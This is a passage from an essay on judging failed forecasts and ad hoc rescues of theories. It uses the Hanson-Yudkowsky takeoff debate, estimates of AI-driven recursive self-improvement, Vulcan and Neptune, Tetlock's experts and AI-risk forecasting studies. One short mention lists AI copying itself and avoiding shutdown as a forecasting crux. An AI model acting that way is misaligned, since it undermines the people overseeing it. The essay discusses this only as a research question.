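| Cyc | Yudkowsky | 4 to 1 |
| Brain emulation | Yudkowsky | 1.5 to 1 |
| Sharing learned content | Hanson | 3 to 1 |
| Sharing algorithms | Hanson | 3 to 1 |
| Computing power | Hanson | 4 to 1 |

If the items are independent, they favour Hanson by 36 to 6, or 6 to 1. But both of the items about sharing depend on whether AI designs would converge. If we count those two as one, Hanson's lead falls to 2 to 1. If we keep them separate but accept the commenters' verdict on learned content, and so give Yudkowsky 3 to 1 on that item, Yudkowsky leads overall by 1.5 to 1.

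The list could also be missing its most important item. One commenter recalled that Hanson's theory implied deep learning couldn't work, because intelligence would require a lot of custom engineering for different skills. Yudkowsky similarly claimed that Hanson did not think something like GPT-3 should exist. If deep learning's success favoured Yudkowsky by 10 to 1, Hanson's 6 to 1 lead would become a lead of about 1.7 to 1 for Yudkowsky.

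However, Yudkowsky did not expect deep learning to work either. A commenter who thought he had done better in the debate counted his dismissal of large, simple neural networks as a major mistake. Hanson wrote in 2011 that future superintelligences would owe their abilities mainly to "vast mental content and computational resources", which is a fair description of a large model trained on much of what people have written. If deep learning's success had a 5% chance on Hanson's theory and 10% on Yudkowsky's, it favours Yudkowsky by only 2:1, which would reduce Hanson's lead from 6:1 to 3:1.

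Nobody can recover these percentages now. Both men could have supplied them in 2008, but they were arguing mostly about events much further away.

### Predictions derived after the fact

Yudkowsky has also claimed, in a discussion years after the debate, that events have supported his views more than Hanson's, and he cited GPT-3 as evidence. He recalled telling Hanson that people can design cars without having a part of the brain for designing cars, which suggested that one general architecture could handle many subjects. The blogger searched the book for this argument and didn't find it. Yudkowsky did say there that a machine able to do biology research about as well as a person could also learn many other jobs. This is a claim about how widely an AI's abilities would extend, and it allows for a very complicated design.

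Yudkowsky may still have made the argument at the time. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* includes only some of the comments on the original posts, and he and Hanson also talked elsewhere. But without a dated statement, we can't tell how confident he was.

Yudkowsky and Hanson had a similar dispute about AlphaGo Zero, which in 2017 learned to play Go at a superhuman level without studying any human games. Yudkowsky took this as evidence that accumulated human knowledge mattered much less than Hanson thought. Hanson replied that his theory had always allowed narrow tools to improve quickly without such knowledge. Language models were later evidence against Yudkowsky's view, since they learn from an enormous amount of human writing. Neither man had said in advance how much a board game should count compared with a more general system.

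In 2008, Hanson tried to derive a testable prediction from Yudkowsky's theory. Yudkowsky had argued that the biggest changes happen when something alters the process of improvement itself, as sex altered evolution. Hanson inferred that the largest jumps in growth should have come with natural selection and human culture, and the next largest with cells, sex, writing and science. He found little sign of this in the fossil record, and the jumps that came with the first humans, farming and industry seemed about equally large.

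Yudkowsky praised the attempt but said he had never thought of deriving such a prediction. He also denied that his theory implied it, because better design doesn't always produce growth. If a new kind of wolf hunts 20% better but uses 10% more energy, the same number of rabbits may support fewer wolves. Hanson responded that if such changes hadn't sped up growth in the past, there was less reason to worry that the next one would. Hanson had supplied an auxiliary assumption linking better design to growth, and Yudkowsky rejected it. They would have had to agree on a replacement before they could test the theory.

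The researcher Paul Christiano, who expects AI to transform the economy more gradually than Yudkowsky does, ran into a related problem when he offered to bet Yudkowsky on almost anything. Yudkowsky expected business more or less as usual until a sudden change, so both men might extend the same trends for the next few years. Christiano answered that if their near-term predictions did match, Yudkowsky could not later cite those years as support for his view. When two theories give the same probability to what happens, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the result favors neither.

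Commenters on that discussion disagreed about whether informal successes should count. One would accept only logarithmic scores, and another accused him of welcoming the researcher Ben Garfinkel's equally informal list of Yudkowsky's errors. Informal evidence can count, but its likelihood ratio should usually be close to 1 unless the theory clearly implied the outcome beforehand.

### AI systems doing AI research

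Most items in the 2023 scoring were side issues. Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about what would happen when AI began to improve AI, and by 2026 there was some direct evidence. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) report in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that Anthropic's Mythos Preview made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, compared with 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI said the share of its research computing devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

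Cunningham and colleagues also estimate whether AI's contribution is large enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself, without any growth in human labour or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. It happens if better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI then speeds up research by enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding further improvements. Their condition is:

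return to research × effect of capability on research × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort are both estimated to have been tripling each year, which makes the return 1. Capability is measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks, and the last term is estimated at about 6.5. AI therefore has to raise research productivity by about 1/6.5, or 15%, for each extra point on the index.

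The best available figure for the actual gain is the fourfold one that Anthropic's engineers reported. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in early 2025, when AI had no clear benefit for engineers. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% a point, compounded. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. But they also think the gain per point has been rising, so an average since early 2025 may understate the latest value.

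The threshold is as uncertain as the 9%. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency has been growing tenfold each year. With that figure, and research effort still tripling each year, the threshold falls to about 7%, and 9% would be enough. But if research effort has been growing ninefold, perhaps because AI now does much of the coding, and efficiency has only tripled, the threshold doubles to about 30%. If AI has only doubled productivity, which is the top of the range in a METR survey of technical workers, the gain is about 4% a point, which is below the threshold in all three cases.

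Fast progress also does not show that AI improvements have begun to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research as a series of development cycles and calculates whether an improvement in one cycle leads to a larger or smaller improvement in the next. In this model, progress can be rapid for other reasons even if the effects of each improvement die away, and the effects can start to compound before progress visibly accelerates. METR's November estimate that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before therefore does not show that the company had passed the threshold where improvements compound.

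The model used by Cunningham and colleagues supports part of Yudkowsky's theory. If human labour and computing power stay fixed, growth slows when the feedback is below the threshold, speeds up when it is above, and stays exponential only when it is exactly at the threshold. Yudkowsky argued much the same in 2008. But crossing the threshold doesn't imply an explosion within weeks. Suppose algorithmic efficiency is tripling each year, and each 1% increase in efficiency raises the rate of further improvement by 1.1%. A thousandfold gain would then take about 4.5 years, compared with 6.3 years if efficiency simply kept tripling.

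Their review also gives some support to Hanson's view of hardware. Algorithmic progress has been faster for the largest training runs (about 2.5x a year) than for small ones (about 1.5x), which suggests that many new algorithms help mainly when computing power is plentiful. If so, an AI confined to one computer might soon run out of useful improvements. But researchers may instead have found algorithms suited to large systems because they were building large systems. In that case, an AI with fixed hardware might look for different algorithms and find them, as Yudkowsky would expect.

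### What the new evidence leaves open

The evidence from 2026 does not settle either topic the blogger left open. On accumulated human knowledge, Cunningham and colleagues cite an argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, which would favour Hanson. But they add that AI might start designing its own training environments. If models learned mainly from these and kept improving, people's accumulated knowledge would matter less, as Yudkowsky argued.

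AI systems have so far been better at concrete optimisation than at major breakthroughs, and their gains from optimisation may shrink quickly. This fits Hanson's picture of many small improvements rather than a few deep insights. But it doesn't show that a deep insight would have less effect than Yudkowsky thought, because no AI is known to have found one of the kind he had in mind.

The new evidence bears more directly on whether self-improvement would be sudden. AI has contributed more and more to AI research, inside large companies with enormous amounts of hardware, without causing an intelligence explosion within weeks. If this was 60% likely under Hanson's theory and 30% likely under Yudkowsky's, it would favour Hanson's by 2 to 1. The ratio could easily be closer to 1, because people still do much of the research and Yudkowsky's argument was about an AI that no longer needs them.

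Whether one developer will pull far ahead also remains open. In November 2026 the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic had similar scores on all three ARC tests, as Hanson would expect if competitors can copy each other. If AI research becomes self-sustaining, Yudkowsky's theory implies that the first company to achieve this could quickly pull far ahead, while Hanson's implies that its improvements would leak to the others, which would largely keep up.

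## When is it legitimate to save a theory by changing an assumption?

Hanson explained away the success of AlphaGo Zero, and Yudkowsky explained away AI's heavy use of computing power. Either explanation might be true, but changing an assumption is an ad hoc rescue if it is done only to remove a conflict with the evidence and nothing else supports it. Such a rescue can be hard to recognise at the time. The astronomer Urbain Le Verrier twice assumed that an unseen planet was disturbing the orbit of a known one, and astronomers found Neptune the first time but no planet the second.

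### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1820s astronomers knew that Uranus did not quite follow the path that Newton's theory predicted. The astronomer Friedrich Bessel considered changing the theory so that the strength of gravity would vary from one body to another. *Dark Energy, Paradigm Shifts, and the Role of Evidence* (Lahav and Massimi, 2014) reports that experiments had ruled this out by the 1840s. Le Verrier and John Couch Adams independently kept the theory and dropped the assumption that astronomers already knew every planet. They calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to explain the motion of Uranus. *Empirical Foundations of Relativistic Gravity* reports that in September 1846 two observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of the position Le Verrier had calculated.

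This was strong evidence. The planets all move in a narrow band around the sky. If Le Verrier's reasoning had been wrong, an unknown planet that happened to lie in that band would have had only about a 1 in 180 chance of being so close to the position he predicted.

Le Verrier then turned to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly with each orbit, mostly because other planets pull on it. In 1859 he found that 38 arcseconds per century of this shift had no explanation, and Simon Newcomb raised the figure to about 43 in 1882. An arcsecond is 1/3,600 of a degree, so the unexplained shift would take more than 8,000 years to add up to one degree. Le Verrier again proposed an unseen planet, this time between Mercury and the Sun. A country doctor wrote to him that he had seen a small dark spot cross the Sun in March 1859. Le Verrier visited him, believed him, and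 announced the discovery of Vulcan in January 1860.

Nobody confirmed that Vulcan existed. Le Verrier kept announcing dates when it would cross the Sun, and adjusted its calculated orbit when it failed to appear. Gershman notes that he died in 1877 still convinced the planet was there. In 1915 Albert Einstein's general theory of relativity accounted for the missing 43 arcseconds without a new planet. *The Planet Nine Hypothesis* (2019) observes that Uranus's odd motion had led to the discovery of a planet, while Mercury's led to new physics.

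### What astronomers could have known

Le Verrier's proposal was reasonable in 1859. He was using the method that had found Neptune, and no rival theory of gravity explained Mercury better. But it was harder to explain why nobody had noticed this planet than it had been with Neptune, which is distant and faint. A planet near the Sun would be bright, and although the glare would usually hide it, astronomers could look for it during an eclipse or as it crossed the Sun's face.

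The object the doctor described was also too light to explain Mercury's motion. *Theoretical terms of contemporary cosmology as intellectual artifacts* (2017) recounts that Le Verrier admitted this but kept believing in Vulcan. Pogossian (2022), in *Vulcan and anomalous displacement of Mercury's perihelion*, simulated the Sun, the eight known planets and Vulcan over about 1,000 years. With the mass Le Verrier suggested, 1/17 of Mercury's, Vulcan would account for only about 1.6 of the 43 unexplained arcseconds per century, even on the most favourable stable orbit. To explain all 43, it would need about 1.6 times Mercury's mass, and would then be about as easy to see as Mercury.

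Someone who wanted to keep Vulcan could have proposed an orbit closer to the Sun, where the glare would hide the planet better. But Vulcan would then have been further from Mercury and would have needed more mass to have the same effect on Mercury's orbit. Pogossian's most favourable orbit is at 0.18 times the Earth's distance from the Sun. At 0.08 times, his figures imply a planet of about 13 times Mercury's mass. Le Verrier could not run a simulation like Pogossian's, but he knew how to calculate the pull of one planet on another.

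The failed searches for Vulcan during seven total eclipses between 1883 and 1908 also mattered. Suppose an astronomer had started out 70% sure that Vulcan existed and thought that each search had an independent 30% chance of finding it if it did. After seven failures, he should have been only about 16% sure. In 1908, astronomers at the Lick Observatory in California declared the question closed. Seven years before Einstein's theory appeared, they could already see that this way of saving Newton's had failed.

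Astronomers could give up Vulcan without giving up Newton's law of gravity, because a ring of small bodies might have had the same effect. Some tried changing the law itself. Lahav and Massimi mention attempts by Asaph Hall in 1894 and Newcomb in 1895, but neither produced the final explanation. An astronomer in 1908 could therefore know that Vulcan was a bad excuse without knowing whether the core theory or some other assumption was wrong.

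### Lakatos's research programmes

The philosopher Karl Popper thought scientists should try to refute their theories, and he described the proposal that Neptune existed as an attempt to shelter Newton's theory from refutation. Imre Lakatos, another philosopher, used the same case against him. A single failed prediction hardly ever makes scientists abandon a successful theory, and in 1846 they would have been wrong to abandon Newton's. Lakatos proposed judging a whole research programme, a series of theories that share the same central claims.

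He called these central claims the hard core. In Newton's programme they were the laws of motion and gravity. The hard core is surrounded by a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions, such as the number of planets, which scientists change when a prediction fails. A programme also has a negative heuristic, which is a rule against blaming the hard core, and a positive heuristic, which is a set of suggestions for developing the belt so that it yields new predictions. In the translation example, the forecaster's hard core is her claim that hand-written rules cannot supply understanding, and her assumption that translating a novel requires understanding is part of the belt.

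A programme is progressive if the changes to its belt lead to new predictions that come true. It is degenerating if the new predictions fail, or if the changes only bring the theory back into line with known results. Proposing Neptune was a progressive change, while proposing Vulcan was a degenerating one because the predictions it led to failed. After an experiment found no sign of the ether, the medium through which light was supposed to travel, the physicists George FitzGerald and Hendrik Lorentz proposed that the ether had electrical effects of exactly the right size to hide it. Gershman quotes Popper's complaint that this "merely served to restore agreement between theory and experiment", which would make it a degenerating change too.

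Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard can judge a programme only in hindsight. A degenerating programme may recover, so its supporters can always ask for more time, and Lakatos set no limit. In the early 1930s, for example, some radioactive decays seemed to break the law of conservation of angular momentum. Niels Bohr was willing to consider that the law was false, while Wolfgang Pauli saved it by proposing an unseen particle, the neutrino. Experimenters did not detect the neutrino until 1956, so a critic in 1950 could have compared it to Vulcan, the planet proposed to explain Mercury's orbit but never found.

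Lakatos accepted that a scientist may reasonably keep working in a degenerating programme, but said she must not hide its poor record. This answers part of the objection, because his standard can be used to assess a programme's record to date, even though it can't be used to predict whether the programme will recover. Nobody in 1950 could be certain that the neutrino existed, but anyone could see that the hypothesis had a better record than Vulcan's. In 1934 Enrico Fermi had used the neutrino in a theory of radioactive decay that physicists could test without detecting the particle itself.

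Lahav and Massimi think astronomers face the same choice today. Galaxies rotate as if they contained far more matter than anyone can see, which may mean that "dark matter" exists or that our theory of gravity, general relativity, is wrong. Lahav and Massimi say that only hindsight will settle such questions, but that general relativity has enough support to justify keeping it for now.

### How experts defend failed forecasts

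The psychologist Philip Tetlock spent almost 20 years collecting experts' forecasts about politics and economics. For each question, the experts divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing, keeping or strengthening its position. *Expert Political Judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's 2005 book of the same name, reports that the experts barely outperformed someone who gave each outcome a one in three chance. Experts who combined many smaller ideas, whom Tetlock called foxes, made better forecasts than those who applied one big idea to everything, whom he called hedgehogs.

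Tetlock also compared how far the experts changed their minds after a surprise with how far they should have under Bayes' rule, given the odds they had stated. Foxes moved about 59% of the required distance and hedgehogs about 19%, and in some exercises hedgehogs moved the wrong way. In the translation example, the forecaster should have gone from 75% to 43%. A typical fox would have stopped at about 56%, and a typical hedgehog at about 69%.

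The experts defended themselves in many ways. Some said the conditions of their forecast had not held, or that an unforeseeable shock had intervened. Some said they were wrong only about the timing, or that they had been almost right because the predicted event nearly happened. Others blamed bad luck, called politics inherently unpredictable, or said they had made the right mistake, since erring in the other direction would have been worse. In many of these defences, the experts blamed chance, an input or an auxiliary assumption, and in none of them did they blame the core theory.

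Any of them can be true. Someone who had expected the Soviet Union to survive could point out that the hardliners' coup attempt in August 1991 might have succeeded. In two studies published in 1998, Tetlock tested how consistently professional observers of world politics use such arguments. In one, the experts tended to reject claims that history had nearly gone differently when those claims threatened their preferred view of the past. In the other, they tended to accept such claims when this protected their own failed forecasts. Both tendencies were stronger in people who preferred simple explanations and firm conclusions.

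Despite the 59% and 19% figures, some of the defences may have been legitimate. An expert who learns that the conditions of her forecast did not hold has good reason to change her mind less than her stated odds would require. But it is hard to see why hedgehogs would have had so much more bad luck than foxes.

The best-known study of failed prophecy is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by Leon Festinger and two colleagues, describes a small group in Chicago that expected a great flood and a rescue by flying saucers. According to the book, when neither came, the members believed more firmly and began to seek converts. *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”* (Kelly, 2025) uses newly opened archives to argue that this account is false. The group had sought converts before the date, its leader recanted afterwards and the members soon dispersed. The researchers had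 also interfered, for instance by inventing psychic messages. Several later studies of other groups found that failed prophecies weakened belief or recruitment. Tetlock's hedgehogs, who mostly revised their beliefs a little in the right direction, are a better guide to how forecasters behave.

### Kurzweil's score

Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, made many predictions for 2009 in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Armstrong and colleagues divided them into 172 statements and asked nine volunteers to judge as many as they could, in random order. A statement counted as true if it had come true by 2011. The volunteers made 531 judgements:

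| Judgement | Share |
|---|---|
| True | 27% |
| Weakly true | 15% |
| Weakly false | 14% |
| False | 32% |
| Could not classify | 11% |

By this count, 42% of the predictions were right, which Armstrong and colleagues consider impressive because many were quite specific. In reviews that Kurzweil commissioned, he scored 102 out of 108 (94%) and 127 out of 147 (86%). One review included the caveat that even the predictions considered wrong "were not all wrong".

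Lenient scoring of borderline predictions does not fully explain the difference. The volunteers' figure rises only to 68% if we count every prediction as correct except those they judged plainly false. The reviews divided the book into fewer predictions, which may explain some of the remaining difference.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that Kurzweil's model, in which computing power keeps growing exponentially, did well but that he uses feedback poorly, so they would trust the model more than his personal judgement. A forecaster who believes he was right 94% of the time has little reason to look for a faulty assumption, whereas one with a score of 42% has about a hundred misses to learn from.

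### When resistance is reasonable

Gershman argues that people can resist evidence against their theories without being irrational. On his account, calling a hypothesis ad hoc means only that it was improbable beforehand and would make the unwelcome result very probable. He counts the hypothesis that Neptune existed as a classic example. Good ad hoc hypotheses differ from bad ones in how probable they were beforehand and how well they predict the result.

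The argument depends on what happens when the original auxiliary assumption is false. Some replacement for it must then be true, and the probability of the outcome is an average over the possible replacements. Let s be this average if the core theory is true. Suppose that the forecaster gave her theory a probability of 0.9 and her auxiliary assumption 0.6, and that a program was certain to translate the novel if her theory was false. Her new odds are then:

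9 × 0.4 × s

If every possible replacement implied that the program would succeed, s is 1 and the probability of her theory falls to 0.783, as in Dorling's calculation. If replacements that implied success have only a fifth of the probability, and the rest implied failure, s is 0.2 and the probability of her theory falls to 0.42. So she can't pick a replacement that fits the result and calculate as though it had been the only alternative.

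Gershman gives two conditions under which s is close to 1: only a few replacements are plausible (he calls this sparsity), and each predicts results almost with certainty (determinism). The result then rules out the replacements that conflict with it, and those that remain explain it fully.

Gershman cites evidence that people think this way. In one experiment, participants invented concepts that applied to some of the numbers from 1 to 1,000, such as being prime. Of these concepts, 83% covered a fifth of the numbers or fewer, which suggests that people favour narrow hypotheses. In another experiment, four-year-olds saw a cause that worked only some of the time, and inferred that something hidden was blocking it. Gershman is explaining why beliefs are robust, and explicitly leaves aside whether people are right to assign blame this way.

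Nineteenth-century astronomers came close to meeting both conditions. They had few ways to explain an odd orbit, and each explanation implied a definite motion. Failed forecasts about AI seldom meet either condition. If AI has not replaced programmers by the predicted date, the forecaster can blame a shortage of chips, poor training data, regulation, cautious managers or a bad benchmark. Each makes the delay somewhat more likely without making it certain. Someone with a theory of intelligence can still discount a failed forecast to some extent, but usually less than the astronomers could discount an odd orbit.

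### Four tests for a changed assumption

These cases suggest four checks. The most useful is whether people with no stake in the theory have reason to accept the new assumption. Anyone with a good telescope could see Neptune, whereas the reported sightings of Vulcan conflicted and came mostly from people looking for it. Similarly, if models fell short of the score a forecaster predicted on SWE-bench Verified, she could cite OpenAI's audit of the benchmark, because the engineers who found the faulty problems weren't trying to defend her forecast.

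The new assumption should also lead to a prediction that could easily fail. Le Verrier did this by giving dates on which Vulcan would cross the Sun. His mistake was to adjust the orbit after each failure without becoming less sure that the planet existed. Chollet's successive ARC tests did better in this respect, because models that had passed the first test initially did badly on the second.

A forecaster who changes an assumption should normally lose some confidence, either in the theory or in her next forecast. If she was 75% sure of the theory before the failure and still is, she needs to show that the outcome was just as likely if the theory was true as if it was false. She should lose more confidence when she needs several excuses at once. If a theory survives only if three independent excuses are all true, and each has a 30% chance of being true, its chance of surviving is under 3%.

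Finally, she should ask whether she would accept the same excuse from a rival. This guards against the inconsistency that Tetlock's 1998 studies found. She may have good reason to treat the two cases differently, as an astronomer in 1908 could accept Neptune and reject Vulcan. But she should be able to point to a difference in the evidence, not just to her greater confidence in her own theory.

A good assumption can fail some of these checks for years, as the neutrino hypothesis did before anyone could detect the particle. Until there is evidence for it, supporters can treat the assumption as a hypothesis worth investigating, but they shouldn't use it to claim that their theory has survived.

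### "Right about AI, but early"

Suppose an optimist forecast that AI would replace most programmers by 2025, because she thinks learning systems will acquire every human skill if they are large enough. A sceptic forecast that learning systems would stop getting better at reasoning by 2025, because he thinks they learn only surface patterns. Both forecasts failed, and each forecaster now claims that only the date was too early.

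Suppose that each was 60% sure of the theory, and gave the forecast an 80% chance of coming true if the theory was true and 20% if it was false. After the failure, each should be about 27% sure of the theory. Saying the forecast was "early" can't raise this figure, because each had already allowed a 20% chance that the date would be wrong even if the theory was true. If they each choose a new date five years later, with the same probabilities, and are wrong again, their confidence should fall to about 9%.

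They can recover some confidence if they have independent evidence about the cause of the delay. These are examples of what they might offer:

| | Optimist | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|
| Reason for the delay | Developers had less computing power than she expected | Developers found a new source of training data |
| Independent check | Sales of AI chips | Records of what the models trained on |
| New prediction | AI replaces most programmers within two years of reaching the computing power she specified | Reasoning stops improving within two years of the new data running out |
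| Result that would undermine the excuse | Computing power grew as fast as she expected | Models without the new data improved just as quickly |

Checking the assumption can make a failed forecast harder to explain. If computing power grew faster than the optimist assumed, her theory implied an even earlier date, so there is a longer delay to explain. The sceptic has a similar problem if he expected progress to stop at a certain amount of computation and developers have already passed it.

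The length of the delay matters too. Armstrong and colleagues allowed Kurzweil two extra years on forecasts made ten years ahead, which seems fair. Deep Blue beat the world chess champion thirty years later than Herbert Simon had forecast a computer would, and it relied mainly on brute force, which he had not expected, so he was wrong about more than the timing. If AI eventually replaces programmers, the optimist will have been right about the outcome, but that outcome will support her theory much less if the AI works in a way she had ruled out.

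Some outcomes would not support either theory very much. Almost everyone expects progress in any one technology to slow down eventually, so a slowdown in 2045 would be little evidence that the sceptic was right about surface patterns. Many people who reject the optimist's theory also expect machines to take over most programming at some point, so that outcome wouldn't do much to support the theory. The sceptic and the optimist each need to predict something that the other's theory makes unlikely, and to give a date.

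The AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* shows one careful way to argue that a forecast was early rather than wrong. The group measured how far progress had fallen behind its scenario and derived later dates from that. It was grading its own work, as Kurzweil's reviewers in effect were, but it also published enough detail for others to check. The optimist and the sceptic could go further and agree, before the next deadline, how many years late a predicted event can be for the forecast still to count as right. Each would then have to allow the other the same leeway they wanted for themselves.

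## How far should a revision spread, and when is a new theory needed?

A person whose forecast has failed usually holds other beliefs that she reached by similar reasoning. She should revise each one only to the extent that it depends on whatever the failure made less credible. Sometimes none of the theories she was considering made the outcome at all likely, and then shifting confidence among them will not help much.

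### Forecasts with a shared support

Suppose the forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to her core theory C, that hand-written rules cannot supply understanding, and 0.8 to her auxiliary assumption X, that translating a novel requires understanding. Suppose also that the rival share r is 0.25. If a program of hand-written rules then translates a novel, the odds on C fall by Dorling's formulas from 2.33 to 1.17, a probability of 0.54, and the odds on X fall from 4 to 0.3, a probability of 0.23.

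She has made two other forecasts. One rests on C: no program of hand-written rules will be teaching literature classes by some later year. The other rests on X: the first program to translate a novel will also notice when someone has removed a chapter. She thinks each forecast has an 80% chance of coming true if the claim it rests on is true, and a 10% chance if it is false, so the probability of each is:

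0.1 + 0.7 × P(supporting claim)

The table also includes a forecast that needs both claims and one for which either claim is enough.

| The forecast rests on | Before the failure | After the failure |
|---|---|---|
| C | 0.59 | 0.48 |
| X | 0.66 | 0.26 |
| Both C and X | 0.49 | 0.10 |
| Either C or X | 0.76 | 0.64 |

The critic would be overreacting if she now dismissed her forecast about literature classes, because C lost only a little credit. She would make the opposite mistake if she blamed X for the failure and still gave the missing chapter a 66% chance.

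The failure also links C and X, which were independent before. If someone later shows that the program used a trick, X is false and C returns to exactly 0.7, because the trick fully explains the translation. But if the program notices the missing chapter, as she forecast, X rises to 0.71 and C falls to 0.21, so the correct forecast would count against her core theory.

### Yudkowsky's record and his arguments

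Forecasts about different things can also come from the same person. Garfinkel (2022), in *On Deference and Yudkowsky’s AI Risk Estimates*, argues that Yudkowsky's early errors should lower people's trust in his estimate of the risk from AI, which was by then close to 100%. In 1999, when he was about 20, Yudkowsky guessed that nanotechnology would arrive by 2010 and expected it to cause human extinction by default. In 2001 he expected his own small team to build an AI that would surpass people, probably around 2008 or 2010. Garfinkel also lists Yudkowsky's side of the debate with Hanson, and several arguments for AI risk that he thinks Yudkowsky treated as nearly decisive despite large gaps.

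Garfinkel concludes that nobody should defer to Yudkowsky more than to anyone else who is smart and has thought about the subject for a long time, but he does not conclude that the risk is small. He also admits that he cherry-picked the examples and that Yudkowsky's record would look better in a fuller survey. Leaving out the correct predictions weakens his argument considerably.

The failed forecasts about nanotechnology and the 2001 project share few technical premises with the later arguments about AI, so they are mainly evidence about Yudkowsky's judgement, which matters to people who rely on his word when estimating the risk. The forecast of a sudden takeoff, as Garfinkel points out, was a central premise of the classic arguments for AI risk. Anyone who comes to doubt that premise should have less confidence in those arguments, whoever made them. This doubt doesn't affect arguments that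 don't use the premise.

One commenter objected that Yudkowsky had published his reasons at length, and that critics should answer them instead of attacking his credibility. Garfinkel largely agreed for cases where people have time to study the arguments, but said that if he had only ten hours to think about the risk from nanotechnology, he might spend most of them working out whom to trust. Both positions are reasonable. An author's record is of little use to a reader who has checked every step of the argument, but most readers take some steps on trust, and the record is evidence about those.

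The AI researcher Richard Ngo objected that making bold claims in a new field leads to a mixed record, and that people with cleaner records have mostly claimed very little. He would correct for Yudkowsky's overconfidence and then give the corrected view substantial weight. He imagined funding an organisation that is useful only if certain of Yudkowsky's claims are true, which Yudkowsky thinks 90% likely and Ngo 10%. Ngo would halve Yudkowsky's figure to 45%, then average it with his own, giving Yudkowsky's 30% of the weight and his own 70%. The result is about 20%, twice Ngo's original figure, and he thought a factor of two rarely decides whether to make a grant.

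Rohin Shah, another AI researcher, replied that the factor could be in the thousands. He had heard second-hand that Yudkowsky put the chance of catastrophe at 99.99%. If so, preventing a pandemic that would kill everyone matters in only 1 in 10,000 futures, because AI kills everyone in the rest. Shah put the chance below 50%, so for him it matters in more than half. When a decision depends on the small probability left over, then, how one corrects an overconfident estimate matters a great deal.

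### Eight weeks of argument about AI risk

People who study each other's arguments may still disagree. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute ran an adversarial collaboration, a joint study by people on opposite sides of a dispute. Its 22 participants disagreed about whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by 2100. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, summarises the project, which they later published in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

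The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts in relevant fields. The 11 concerned participants were all experts, whom staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and others in the effective altruism movement had suggested. For eight weeks the participants read background material, made forecasts, and argued online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The participants' main task was to find cruxes, meaning questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would most change their estimates for 2100.

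| | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Chance of AI that outperforms people at over 95% of economically relevant work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Date when AI replaces people as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Chance of some very bad outcome from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

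Many participants said the arguments did not cause the small changes in their estimates. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding was probably not the main obstacle.

The short-term questions explained little of the disagreement. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer to one of the top cruxes would close the gap between the two groups by about 5% on average, or 1.2 percentage points out of 22.7. Questions about the economy and about many AI capabilities did worse. A dramatic question can still be useless as a crux. In an example from the Forecasting Research Institute, Eve puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 3%, and would still put it at 3% if a cyberattack killed or injured at least 100 people before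 2030.

If either the sceptics or the concerned group is right about the AI of 2030, we should trust that group somewhat more as a forecaster. But our trust in its estimate for 2100 should rise much less, because the groups disagree mostly about later events, such as whether an advanced AI would find it hard to kill everyone. They also start from different comparisons. The sceptics noted that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group noted that people drove many large mammals extinct when they arrived.

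The 2022 tournament had produced a similar stalemate after four months of discussion. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the tournament's strongest believers in AI risk made extreme long-range forecasts but not extreme short-range ones. Perhaps their long-range views rested on different premises, or perhaps people are bolder when nobody will check the answer for decades. Either way, their short-range forecasts are a poor test of their long-range ones.

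Twenty-two people are a small sample, and others might find better cruxes. Scholars who have taken part in adversarial collaborations report more changes of belief. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% said that someone had changed their beliefs, 24% said nobody had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some in the last group had learned when each side's theory holds. Learning this is easier when the two sides can run an experiment than when they have to wait until 2100 for the outcome.

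### When none of the theories is true

The sceptics and the concerned group may both be wrong about how AI will develop, in a way that neither has imagined. A set of hypotheses is misspecified if none of them is true.

Suppose a researcher is considering two theories about learning systems. On theory A, the best model has a 10% chance of passing each new reasoning test within a year, and on theory B it has a 40% chance. The true chance is 80%, because of a factor that neither theory includes. She starts with equal confidence in both theories, and models pass 16 of the next 20 tests. If the tests are independent, this result favours B over A by about 850 million to 1. She is now practically certain of B, even though under B the expected number of passes was eight and the chance of 16 or more was about 1 in 3,000.

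Bayes' rule worked correctly here. It compared the two theories and chose the less inaccurate one. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, give a general result, which holds approximately under fairly mild conditions. After n outcomes, confidence in a theory is proportional to:

initial confidence × e^(−n(d − d*))

Here d measures how far the theory's probabilities are from the true ones, and d* is the smallest such distance among the theories under consideration. In the example, d is about 1.36 for A and 0.33 for B, so B gains on A by a factor of about 2.8 with each test. Because only the difference between d and d* matters, confidence still shifts to the least wrong theory when every theory is badly wrong, and the calculation doesn't show that they all are.

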